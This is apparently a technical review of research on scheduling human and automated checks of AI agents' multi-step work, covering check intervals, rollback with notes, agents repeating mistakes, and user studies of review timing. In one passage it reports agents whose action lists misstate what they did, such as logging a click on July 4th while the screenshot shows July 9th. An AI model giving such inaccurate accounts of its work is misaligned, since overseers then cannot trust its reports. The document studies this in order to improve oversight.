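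In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested several policies on the same 100 new chains, including no checks, voting among repeated answers, a check after each step, rollback, and step checks combined with rollback. They fixed the rule for choosing a policy in advance and allowed a failure rate of at most 10%. They counted each check as 0.874 calls, based on how many tokens GPT-6 Astra used to give a yes-or-no verdict. Under the rule, they chose rollback with a check every four steps. This policy failed on one chain in 100 and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast. It used the fewest calls of the policies that demonstrably met the limit.

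The basic formula gives 23.8 calls at this price, so the forecast of 25.2 must include something else. If the checker sometimes rejected correct work, that would raise the number of calls. Sometimes accepting wrong work could explain the failed chain, because a perfect checker with unlimited retries lets no errors through.

Voting also worked but took much more computation. In a small trial, GPT-6 Astra solved all six chains with 15 votes on every step, which takes 240 calls for 16 steps. A reliable check avoids most of that computation, even if the check itself takes nearly as much as a step.

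### Why reading time favours short intervals

To check a block, the program in this experiment needed only the block's first and last numbers. Any wrong step made the last number wrong, so a correct last number meant that every step was correct, and checking 16 steps took no more work than checking four. Automated tests are similar because they examine what a finished program does, not how the agent wrote it. A human reviewer, however, usually has to read the code changes, and twice as many changes take roughly twice as long.

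An appendix to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* works out what happens if the cost of a check is purely proportional to the work checked. With a cost of r per step and no fixed part, the total per step is

(1 + r) · exp(k/M)

This always grows with k, so the best interval is a single step. Combining reviews saves no reading, and a longer interval lets each mistake spoil more work. If human reviews had no fixed overhead, people would do best to watch agents continuously.

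Real reviews have both parts. The reviewer has to stop other work, recall what the task was and open the right files, however little there is to read. With this fixed cost c, and with r and w now counted per step, one attempt at k steps costs wk + rk + c, and the average per step is

(w + r + c/k) · exp(k/M) = (w + r) · (1 + c′/k) · exp(k/M), where c′ = c/(w + r)

Since w + r doesn't depend on k, the best interval is the exact one above with c′ in place of c. When errors are rare, it reduces to the rule already given for silent errors:

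k = (√(c′² + 4c′M) − c′)/2, or about √(cM/(w + r)) when errors are rare

A higher fixed cost lengthens the best interval, while higher reading or redoing costs shorten it, equally per unit of cost. At the best interval, the total cost per step, beyond the cost w of doing the work once, is about r + 2√(c(w + r)/M). The choice of interval affects only the second term, because the first is the cost of reading everything once.

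The total number of calls can depend heavily on whether each check uses a fixed number or uses more for each step read. Suppose someone checks GPT-6 Astra's chain every four steps and finds that each check uses 16 calls. A check might always use 16 calls, or it might use 4 plus 3 for each step read. The whole chain uses 97.8 calls in either case. If each check always uses 16 calls, switching to a single check after step 16 reduces the total by 27%, to 71.4 calls. If the number depends on the steps read, the same change increases the total by 55%, to 151.7 calls, and four steps was already the best interval.

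Choosing an interval requires timing reviews of different sizes, because the average length of a review doesn't separate the fixed time from the reading time. If a review of 4 steps takes 16 units of time and a review of 8 steps takes 28, then reading takes 3 units per step and the fixed part of each review takes 4. In practice the times will vary, so separating the two parts will take more than two reviews.

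A quick automated check after each step can make long intervals worthwhile again. Zhao and colleagues calculate an example for a chain of 1,020 steps with a 5% chance of error at each step. A complete check takes 2 calls. A quick check takes 0.2 calls, lets through 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The table gives the version of each policy that uses the fewest calls; the policy without complete checks is allowed up to a 5% risk that the chain fails.

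| Policy | Quick checks per step | Steps between complete checks | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete checks only | 0 | about 5 | 1.81 |
| Quick checks only | 2 | none | 1.63 |
| Both | 1 | 51 | 1.41 |

The quick check catches 99% of the errors, and the interval is ten times longer, as the formula for partial checks predicts. The prices in this calculation are invented, but the result suggests that good tests may reduce the number of human reviews more than a somewhat better agent would.

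### A perfect checker and uneven errors

Each block of multiplications and additions reduces to one multiplication and one addition, so a program could check the agent's work by combining the block's constants and computing the right answer directly. Zhao and colleagues did not count the computation used for this check, and they describe the contest as a test of choosing a policy when such a check is available. Most users of agents lack one, since anyone who could compute the right answer to a real task so easily wouldn't need the agent. No human reviewer took part, so the results don't measure how many errors people catch or how long they take.

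The errors were also less regular than the formula assumes. When GPT-6 Astra repeated the same step many times, its error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a statistical model with a single error rate fit the results poorly. The cost forecasts were still good, probably because few if any steps were so hard that GPT-6 Astra kept failing on them.

Zhao and colleagues show that the formula can still bound the expected number of calls when errors are not independent. If each step's error probability stays between two limits, whatever happened earlier, the expected number of calls lies between the formula's values at those limits. For example, if the 16-step chain is checked every four steps, each check uses one call, and error rates stay between 2% and 10%, the expected total is between 21.7 and 30.5 calls. The limits must also hold after every rollback. If the agent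 is certain to repeat a mistake when it retries a step, that step's error probability is 100% and the upper limit on the expected total is infinite.

### Agents that repeat their mistakes

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes between states from which a retry can succeed and states from which it can't, which look the same after one failure. If the chance of success from a given state is p, the chance that R independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^R. This approaches zero as R grows if p is above zero, but stays at 1 if p is zero. A mixture of both kinds of state therefore leaves an error floor, a share of failures that no number of retries removes.

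*Blind Spots* (2026) suggests how large this share might be for agents. Each model made 32 separate attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large language model, succeeded in 72.8% of single attempts and solved 92.0% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of 32 failures in a row would have been about one in 10¹⁸, but 8% of the tasks remained unsolved. The true share may be lower than 8%, because the model might have solved some of these tasks on a 33rd attempt. Each attempt also started from scratch, and an agent that rolls back to a point partway through a task may do better or worse.

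Even so, we can use the figures to estimate when to stop retrying. Suppose the agent can never solve 8% of tasks and solves each of the others 79% of the time, which gives the same overall success rate of 72.8%. The chance that a task is unsolvable is then 29% after one failure, 67% after two and 91% after three. Real tasks vary more, so stopping after three failures would miss a few that the agent would eventually solve, but a fourth identical attempt is rarely a good use of a reviewer's time.

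Partial repetition also changes the interval. If each retry repeats the original mistake with probability p, a mistake leads to 1/(1 − p) rejections on average instead of one. The cost of each mistake rises by the same factor, so the best interval becomes

k = √(c(1 − p)M/(w + r))

If p is 0.75, the agent redoes the block four times per mistake. The best interval is then half as long, and the waste that depends on the interval doubles. These figures leave out new mistakes made during the retries, which is reasonable when errors are rare.

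How often agents repeat themselves depends on what they remember. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested a system that lets an agent return to an earlier save, restoring both the files and the agent's own record of the conversation. They used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, a program told the agent the first requirement it had not met, and a run ended after five failures in a row on the same one. The results for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, were:

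| After a failed submission | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Roll back files and conversation, with a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Roll back files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Roll back the conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |

Rolling back without a note was worse than not rolling back at all, because the agent lost the evidence of its mistake. The settings probably exaggerated this effect. The model always chose the most likely next word, so it would tend to take the same action again when returned to the same state and conversation. A model with more randomness would sometimes try something else.

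One task, run on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows how a note helps. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over after each failure recovered the files but lost the repair. It made 26 more attempts and failed in various ways, much as the formula predicts for long intervals, because it had to get everything right at once each time. An agent that rolled back to just before the cataloguing step, with a note about the harmful setting, met all ten requirements.

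Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their agent, which used DeepSeek-V3, carried out simulated science experiments, and an automated reviewer decided when to roll back. The agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without any recovery. Rollback alone raised this slightly, to 69.4%, while notes alone raised it to 70.5% and both together raised it to 76.8%.

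A note that only forbids the failed action may not be enough. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when small language models repeated a command right after seeing it fail, telling them not to repeat it did not make them do so less often. That result, too, holds only for models that always choose the most likely next word. The notes in Zhuang and colleagues' system could also record which assumptions had turned out to be false and which alternatives remained. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes a similar procedure. The system returns to the earliest suspected step, tells the agent what it did last time and asks for a new plan.

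A good note often isn't enough to help a stuck agent recover. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and restarted each one twice from the same point, with the same explanation of what had gone wrong. Agents recovered in 8% of cases when they could only continue and in 30% when they could roll back. Even with rollback, 35 runs failed again, and in such cases a person may have to do the step or change the task.

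The reviewer needs some time after each rejection to write a useful note. Like restart time, this time depends mainly on the number of rejections and is not a reason to review less often. If a note lowered the chance that the agent repeats a mistake from 0.75 to 0.25, the number of rejections per mistake would fall from 4 to 1.3, and the best interval would be 1.7 times as long.

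## Forty-eight people checking agents at scheduled points

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied checking by people, whereas a program did all the checking in the GPT-6 Astra experiment. The researchers observed how users look for an agent's mistakes, built a model of that process to schedule the checks, and tested the schedule with 48 people. Tasks took 13.54% less time than when people checked only at the end.

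### How people look for an agent's mistake

The preliminary study had eight participants and three existing agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The five tasks were planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking game. Participants thought aloud as they worked, checking every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

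Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the result was so far from the request that the agent had wasted its time. Checking every step didn't solve the problem either, and another participant would "rather do it [themselves]".

The most common error was a mismatch between what an agent reported and what it did. In one case the list of actions said that the agent had clicked on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. To find such errors, participants usually went through the same four stages:

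1. They compared the final screenshot with the result they wanted (confirmation).
2. If it was wrong, they skimmed the whole history and then went through it step by step from the beginning until they found the mistake (diagnosis).
3. They told the agent how to fix it (correction).
4. They waited while the agent worked from that step to the end again (redo).

One exception was a participant who knew Overcooked well and skipped the cooking to go straight to the serving, where the mistake was. Some people fixed small errors in the finished file themselves. In other cases it was unclear whether the agent had made a mistake, such as when it booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The model leaves these cases out by assuming that every result is clearly right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip steps, and that one wrong step makes everything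 after it wrong.

### Scheduling the checks

Let c be the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and w the time the agent needs to redo one step. Suppose the user has accepted everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If the result is right, the user accepts it and the agent continues from j. If the first wrong step is m, the user inspects the steps from i + 1 to m, the agent redoes those from m to j, and everything before m counts as accepted. The expected time to finish the task is

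T(i, j) = c + P(no error)·V(j) + Σ P(first error at m)·[d(m − i) + w(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and V is the expected time to finish from a given accepted step with the best choice of later checks. The formula omits the agent's first pass through the task because it takes the same time under every schedule. It also omits correction time because every mistake needs one correction, no matter when the user finds it.

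Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

With only step 5 left, the user has to check after it. There is a 15% chance of an error, which costs one unit of diagnosis and one of redoing and puts the user back in the same position. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. With steps 4 and 5 left, a single check at the end takes 2.39 units on average, while stopping after step 4 as well takes about 3. Continuing in this way gives the whole schedule:

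| Last accepted step | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | after step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | after step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | after step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | after step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 (start) | after step 2 | 7.51 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user therefore checks after steps 2 and 5. This takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The paper's text seems to describe checks after steps 2, 3 and 5 instead. This appears to be a numbering slip, because the text's pairs of starting points and checks match the table if each starting point is the next step to run. The schedule with three checks would take about 7% longer.

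### The rule for keeping the good steps

The model also implies a square-root rule. With a check every k steps, confirmation costs c/k per step. Errors occur with probability e per step, and the first wrong step lies on average in the middle of the interval. The user then inspects about k/2 steps to find it, and the agent redoes about k/2 steps. The cost per step is

c/k + e·(k/2)·(d + w)

which is lowest at

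k = √(2c/(e(d + w))), or √(2cM/(d + w))

This rule has the 2 from Young's formula. The formula for silent errors lacks it because a failed check there discards the whole interval, whereas here the reviewer keeps the good work before the mistake. In the five-step example, the rule gives an interval of 1.8 steps at the error rate of the first two steps and 2.7 at the average rate of the last three, compared with 2 and 3 in the exact schedule.

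Maintenance engineers studied the same tradeoff long before AI agents existed. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe a machine that may be broken without anyone knowing. Frequent inspections are expensive, but if they are rare, the machine stays broken for longer. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the average time between a failure and its discovery as half the inspection interval, under a simple approximation.

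Finding the first wrong step saves time only if inspecting a step (d) is faster than redoing it (w), because correcting an error takes (k/2)·(d + w) with diagnosis and kw if the agent redoes all k steps in the interval. In the image-editing task, inspecting a step took about 3 seconds and redoing it took 10, so diagnosis saved time. If a person needs a minute to understand what an agent did in 10 seconds, it's faster to have the agent redo the interval, provided it doesn't repeat the mistake.

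An appendix to the paper gives a full set of times only for image editing: 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. With a 9% chance of error per step, the rule gives an interval of 4.1 steps. The table shows the full model's results for a 12-step task with equally spaced checks. Its times exclude the agent's first pass, which takes 120 seconds, and the time spent explaining corrections.

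| Check after | Expected extra time |
|---|---|
| every step | 147 s |
| every 2 steps | 95 s |
| every 3 steps | 82 s |
| every 4 steps | 80 s |
| every 6 steps | 84 s |
| step 12 only | 116 s |

Checking every step takes longer than checking only at the end, which supports the participant who would rather have done the task alone. Checking every three to six steps takes at most about 4 seconds longer than the best interval in the table. When all steps are equally reliable, dynamic programming can't improve much on a fixed interval. No schedule under the model can take less than 77 seconds, so checking every four steps takes at most 3 seconds longer than the best possible schedule.

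### The experiment

In the main experiment, participants worked with a simulated agent. They saw prepared screenshots and a list of actions at each check, and a message that the agent was working between checks. This let Zhou and colleagues set the agent's speed and choose where it went wrong. They based the errors on real failures, such as an agent that didn't replace an out-of-stock item.

The 48 participants came from a university community, and 85% of them used language models at least weekly. Each did every type of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the scheduled checks. The two versions had different content, such as office supplies in one shopping list and fitness equipment in the other, but the error was in the same place. The order varied between participants. Each person also did one trial without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time. A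 session took about 15 minutes.

The confirmation and diagnosis times in the model came from a pilot study with ten people, and the researchers updated these times after every five to ten participants. The table shows the settings and results. The times for checking only at the end are the times with scheduled checks plus the reported savings.

| Task | Steps | Success per step | Redoing a step | Check only at the end | Scheduled checks | Time saved |
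|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 15.6% |
| All, as reported | | | | 264.7 s | 228.9 s | 13.5% |

The reported overall times are somewhat lower than the averages of the three tasks, which are 273.2 and 235.2 seconds, a saving of 13.9%. The statistical test for Overcooked covers only 41 people, while the overall test covers all 48. The paper doesn't explain either difference, but neither changes the result much.

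Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most also disagreed that the extra checks had interrupted their work. Six of the seven trials in each session contained an error, so participants had more reason than usual to want checks.

Their preferences also depended on the task. One participant wanted more checks for planning a trip but only a final one for adding groceries to a cart. Shopping had the least reliable steps of the three tasks, so under the model, it needed frequent checks, even though many participants considered it trivial. People who choose their own interval may therefore check most often where a mistake seems important and too rarely where mistakes are common.

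### Early and late errors

Almost all of the benefit came in tasks where the error was near the start. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the error was early and by about 2% when it was in the middle. When the error was late, they made the task 4.5% longer.

In the image-editing task, for example, suppose the agent makes its only mistake at step 2 of 12. It has to redo 11 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only three if the user checks after step 4. If the mistake comes at step 11, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the user with scheduled checks has also spent time on two earlier checks that found nothing. The table compares the model's predictions for checks every four steps with the measured results for all three tasks combined.

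| Position of the error | Predicted saving, 10 s per check | Predicted saving, 15 s per check | Measured saving, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (step 2 of 12) | 23% | 19% | 29% |
| Middle (step 6) | 14% | 9% | 2% |
| Late (step 11) | 2% | −3% | −4.5% |

The second column of predictions is there because the 10-second figure seems too low. With that figure and one error at a random position, the predicted times for image editing are 225 seconds with a check only at the end and 193 seconds with a check every four steps. Participants took 233 and 216 seconds. If each stop took 15 seconds, both predictions would be within 4 seconds of the measured times, and the best interval would be about five steps. People may have needed the extra few seconds to notice that the agent had stopped and to resume it. This is only a rough test, since the actual schedule may have differed from one check every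 four steps, and it doesn't explain why the saving for errors in the middle was so small.

Real agents also seem to benefit most from early correction when they have misunderstood the goal. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. Over more than 6,000 runs, clarifying the goal lost nearly all of its benefit after the first 10% of the work. By then, the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts had fallen from 78% to about the same level as without clarification. Supplying missing input data still helped until about halfway through. These agents received information instead of a rollback, so the results don't measure the time saved. But they suggest that a first check should cover the agent's understanding of the goal, which a reviewer may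 be able to judge before there is much work to inspect.

### Runs with no error and runs with several

All the trials that Zhou and colleagues compared contained an error, but at the stated success rates, about a third of real runs would have none. In those runs every check before the last is wasted, so the average saving in use might be smaller than in the experiment.

However, the same rates also imply that about a third of runs would have two or more errors, counting new mistakes made while redoing work. Extra checks help most in those runs. For image editing, with the appendix's times and a check every four steps, the model gives the following savings compared with checking only at the end:

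| Errors in the run | Share of runs | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | −20 s |
| One | 35% | 32 s |
| Two or more | 33% | about 96 s |
| All runs | 100% | 36 s |

So the average benefit over all runs is slightly higher than in runs with exactly one error. As a share of the total time, it is about 15% instead of 14%. At these error rates, the experiment probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit by leaving out the runs without errors.

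This changes once agents become more reliable. At the success rates in the experiment, an agent would finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task and raised the success rate per step from 60% to 99%. At 70% and below, the paper reports a check after nearly every step, although its formula gives one after every second step with the times in the appendix. The number of checks fell quickly once the rate passed 80%, and at 99% the best schedule was a single check at the end. The square-root rule gives an interval of 12.4 steps at 99%, so a much longer task would still need checks along the way.

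### Waiting time and attention

The experiment timed each task from start to finish. On average, 78% of that time was spent waiting for the agent, 13% on confirmation and 9% on diagnosis. Scheduled checks reduced diagnosis by 17% and redoing by 22%, which more than made up for the additional confirmations.

Someone who does other work while the agent runs would count only the time spent confirming and diagnosing. In the image-editing task with one error at a random position, a user who checks only at the end spends 20 seconds confirming and about 20 diagnosing. A user who checks every four steps spends 40 seconds confirming and about 8 diagnosing. The scheduled checks shorten the task by 32 seconds but take 8 more seconds of the user's attention.

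If only the user's own time matters, w drops out of the rule:

k = √(2c/(e·d))

For image editing this gives 8.6 steps instead of 4.1. The real interval would probably be even longer, because a user who has turned to other work needs time to return to the task, which adds to c. The experiment doesn't show how long this takes, because its participants had nothing else to do while they waited.

The results help separate the fixed part of a check from the time spent reading steps. Participants spent 38% less time on each confirmation when they checked more often, because there were fewer steps to consider, whereas the model assumes that confirmation takes the same time whatever the interval. If a scheduled check covered four steps on average and a final check twelve, the fixed part would take as long as reading about nine steps, which is about 70% of the time for a four-step check. This estimate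 is rough because the four-step average is a guess for two of the three tasks.

If reading each step takes time r, the rule changes only slightly. After a mistake, the reviewer has to read only the redone half of the interval again, so (d + w) becomes (d + w + r).

### What the simulations add

People in the experiment tried only two schedules. One was a single check at the end, which Zhou and colleagues chose as the comparison because most current agents work that way. They tested other schedules by simulation, giving each step the same chance of becoming a checkpoint and varying that chance from about one check per task to one per step. They ran each version 5,000 times with the settings of the three tasks.

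With very few checks, errors led to a lot of repeated work, and with very many, confirmation took up most of the extra time. The best random version used as many checks as the model's schedule and took only slightly longer. This suggests that for short tasks the number of checks matters more than their exact positions.

In a long task, randomly placed checks would be worse than equally spaced ones. An error is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so if random checks come every k steps on average, the user and the agent each have to go back about k steps instead of k/2. With the best interval for each method, random checks add about 41% more overhead than equally spaced ones, not counting overhead that doesn't depend on the interval. In tasks of 8 to 16 steps, the compulsory check at the end limits this difference.

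The simulations did not include equally spaced checks, which would have been the harder test. In the image-editing example, where the error rate is the same throughout, a check every four steps does almost as well as the full model. Dynamic programming is more useful when the steps differ. In another simulation of 16 steps, the first five had a 90% chance of success, the next four 75% and the last seven 95%. The best schedule had more checks among the four unreliable steps. With the image-editing times, the square-root rule gives intervals of 3.9, 2.5 and 5.5 steps for the three parts.

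The group also simulated a task in which confirmation took 5 seconds at the first step and rose by half a second with each later step. The best schedule then had longer intervals towards the end, where checks took more time. Checking time could plausibly rise in real work too, as a user may need to remember more of the task to judge its later steps. But if the user reads only the work done since the last check, the time depends on the length of the interval, not on how far the task has progressed.

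The estimated chance of success can also change as the user learns how well an agent handles a task. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate and checking less often once the agent has done well, as one participant would with a new employee. They did not test this. They also propose requiring a check before high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated error rate.

### Diagnosis takes longer in real work

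Three seconds per step is realistic for screenshots of a shopping cart, but the records of most agents are much harder to read. For *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent runs, experts in computer science needed 30 to 40 minutes per run to label the errors throughout. That is more work than finding the first error, but Zhang and colleagues' experts took almost as long to find a single decisive mistake.

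Agents' runs are hard to review partly because they are long. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. The study therefore had a language model mark the likely errors first, and four annotators checked its suggestions against the record. Marking likely errors first could also make d much smaller for ordinary reviewers, as long as they look beyond the marked passages when the suggestions are wrong.

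People also disagree about which steps are wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently judged every step of a set of failed runs. Their agreement was 0.538, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, even though they had to support each judgement with evidence from the run. Agreement was only 0.378 on what became of an error later in the run. In the model, however, a user who goes through the steps always recognises the first wrong one.

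Slower diagnosis favours shorter intervals, but the same difficulties also slow confirmation, which favours longer ones. If both took ten times as long as in the image-editing task while the agent's speed stayed the same, the best interval would rise from 4.1 to 7.5 steps. Inspecting a step (d) would then take 30 seconds and redoing it (w) only 10, so discarding the whole interval would be quicker than inspecting its steps. But a user who hasn't found the mistake can't tell the agent what to do differently.

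Interviews with people who use agents for research suggest that much of the time a review takes is fixed, regardless of the length of the run. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers and research engineers how long their agents usually ran and how long they needed to make sense of the results. One whose runs took 5 to 30 minutes needed 30 minutes to an hour. Most of those with runs of one to four hours needed one to two hours. Two people had runs that could last more than 19 hours, and both estimated that they needed two hours or more. These are rough estimates from memory, and "two hours or more" could include very long reviews, but review time seems to grow much more slowly than the length of the run. This may be partly because people read long runs selectively, which would leave more of the work unchecked.

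## Where to put a fixed number of reviews

The formulas so far give an interval, which determines the number of reviews. But often the number is fixed first, as when a manager can review an agent's work only three times and has to decide when. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, look for the best places to put a fixed number of reviews. Their main result is that the intervals between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on.

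### An agent that drifts between reviews

The agent in this model produces work in a set number of stages, such as the ten sections of a report. The person knows what each stage should contain, but the agent has only a short description. Misalignment is the squared difference between what the agent produced and what the person wanted. The agent learns what the person wants at each review, and its guesses get worse with every stage after that. In the simplest version, the first stage after a review has an expected misalignment of 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on.

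At each review, the person reads the whole draft from the beginning and comments on it, and the agent revises it without any rollback. The revision leaves a fraction f of the misalignment in the stages produced since the previous review, so f is roughly analogous to 1 − q, the share of errors that a check misses. An interval of k stages therefore keeps a misalignment of f·(1 + 2 + … + k), or f·k(k + 1)/2. If the agent finishes u stages after the final review, they keep their full misalignment of u(u + 1)/2.

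Let r be the cost of reading one stage, in the same units as misalignment. A review after stage 4 costs 4r, and a review after stage 8 costs 8r. This gives

total cost = f · Σ k(k + 1)/2 + u(u + 1)/2 + r · Σ s

The first sum is over the reviewed intervals, and the second is over the stage numbers s at which reviews take place. A fixed cost c per review would add the same amount to every schedule with the same number of reviews, so the model leaves it out.

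### Why the intervals never shrink

Suppose two neighbouring intervals have 5 and 3 stages. Moving the review between them one stage earlier makes them 4 and 4. The first interval loses its fifth stage, which has a misalignment of 5f, and the second gains a fourth stage, which has a misalignment of 4f. The draft improves, and the person has one stage less to read. With intervals of 4 and 3 stages, the same move leaves the draft equally good and still saves reading. So the best schedule never puts a longer interval before a shorter one, which is Luo and Ding's theorem. The argument assumes only that misalignment grows with the time since the last review and that later reviews take more work.

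The same reasoning gives the size of the increase. Moving a review slightly later costs r in reading for each stage, adds misalignment at a rate of about fk to the interval before it, and removes it at a rate of f times the next interval. These balance when

next interval = k + r/f

If reading takes almost no time, the intervals should be about equal. Luo and Ding prove that they then differ by at most one stage, because the stages may not divide evenly.

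Intervals grow in this model because the person rereads old work at each review. If the person read only the new stages, or if every review took the same effort, the timing of the earlier reviews would not affect the total effort of reviewing up to the last one. Moving a review between two others would then change only the misalignment, and equal intervals would be best. If the person rereads a tenth of the old draft each time, each interval should be longer than the one before by only a tenth of r/f.

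This makes the result more relevant to some kinds of work than others. Version-control software can show a programmer only the changes since the last accepted save, so code reviews need not get longer as the project grows. Someone reviewing an essay may have to reread it from the start to judge whether a new section fits the argument. Zhou and colleagues' simulation, in which checks took longer later in the task, also gave longer intervals towards the end.

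Luo and Ding also explain the theorem by saying that early reviews quickly narrow down what the agent might do. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't depend on it, because the model assumes that the agent drifts equally fast after every review.

### Ten stages and three reviews

The paper includes a short procedure for finding the best schedule. It starts with reviews after stages 1, 2 and 3, then adds the remaining stages one at a time, each where it least increases the total of reading and misalignment. Adding a stage to the first interval delays all three reviews, so it adds 3r of reading. Adding it to the second interval adds 2r, and adding it to the third adds r. In each case it also adds f(k + 1) of misalignment, where k is the interval's current length. A stage after the last review adds no reading but adds u + 1 of misalignment.

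The table shows the procedure for ten stages with f = 0.5 and r = 0.6. The middle columns give the cost of adding a stage in each place, and in each row the stage goes where that cost is lowest.

| Stage added | First interval | Second interval | Third interval | After the last review | Intervals so far | Unreviewed stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
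| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 |

The best intervals are 1, 3 and 4 stages, so the reviews come after stages 1, 4 and 8, and nobody reviews the last two stages. The total cost is 19.3. The rule above predicts intervals that each grow by 1.2 stages, which roughly matches these intervals after rounding.

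Spacing the reviews almost equally, after stages 2, 5 and 8, costs 19.5, only 1% more than the best schedule. This spacing would be the best if reading cost half as much, and among the best at the original reading cost if the person read only new work. Intervals that shrink from 4 to 3 to 2 stages cost 22.5, which is 17% more than the best.

Most people would check the end of a piece of work before accepting it, and Luo and Ding suggest placing the last review there. In the example, the best schedule with a final review has reviews after stages 2, 5 and 10 and a cost of 22.2. Near-equal spacing again does almost as well, with reviews after stages 3, 6 and 10 and a cost of 22.4.

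The number of reviews matters about as much as their exact positions. With the best positions for each number, the cost is 24.1 for one review, 20.0 for two, 19.3 for three and 19.5 for four. These figures leave out the fixed cost c of each review, so two reviews are better than three if c is above 0.7.

Fixing the number of reviews can even lead to a bad schedule when the reading cost r is very high. The paper also proves that the best places for three reviews are then right at the start, after stages 1, 2 and 3. In the example, this happens once r exceeds 6. At that threshold, the total cost is 65.5 with the three early reviews, 55 with no reviews and 49 with a single review after stage 3, so a person whose reading cost is that high should do fewer reviews.

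### Related-work sections and web pages

Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two tasks, each with ten stages. In one, the agent wrote related-work sections for 40 papers from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It saw only each paper's title and abstract and added one paragraph per stage. In the other, it built ten web pages one section at a time, each page from a short request. A longer document described what each page should be like, but the agent couldn't see it.

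No people took part. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, was the agent in both tasks. For the related-work sections, DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted as the human reviewer, with access to the published section, and also judged the results. For the web pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both reviewer and judge, using screenshots and the design document. The judge scored each result from 1 to 10 on two criteria, such as coverage and factual accuracy. It scored the six versions three times, in a different order each time, and the researchers used the median.

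In the table, the numbers after ± are standard errors. "Reading" is the sum of the draft's lengths at each review, measured in tokens for the related-work sections and in stages for the web pages.

| Reviews after stages | Intervals | Related work: reading | Related work: quality | Web pages: reading | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
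| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Three reviews clearly improved the related-work sections, raising their score by about one point, and the timing of the reviews hardly mattered. The five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, and the standard error of the difference between any two is up to 0.25 if we treat the scores as independent. The standard error may be somewhat smaller because every schedule used the same papers, but a gap of 0.05 points is still weak evidence of a difference between rising and near-equal intervals.

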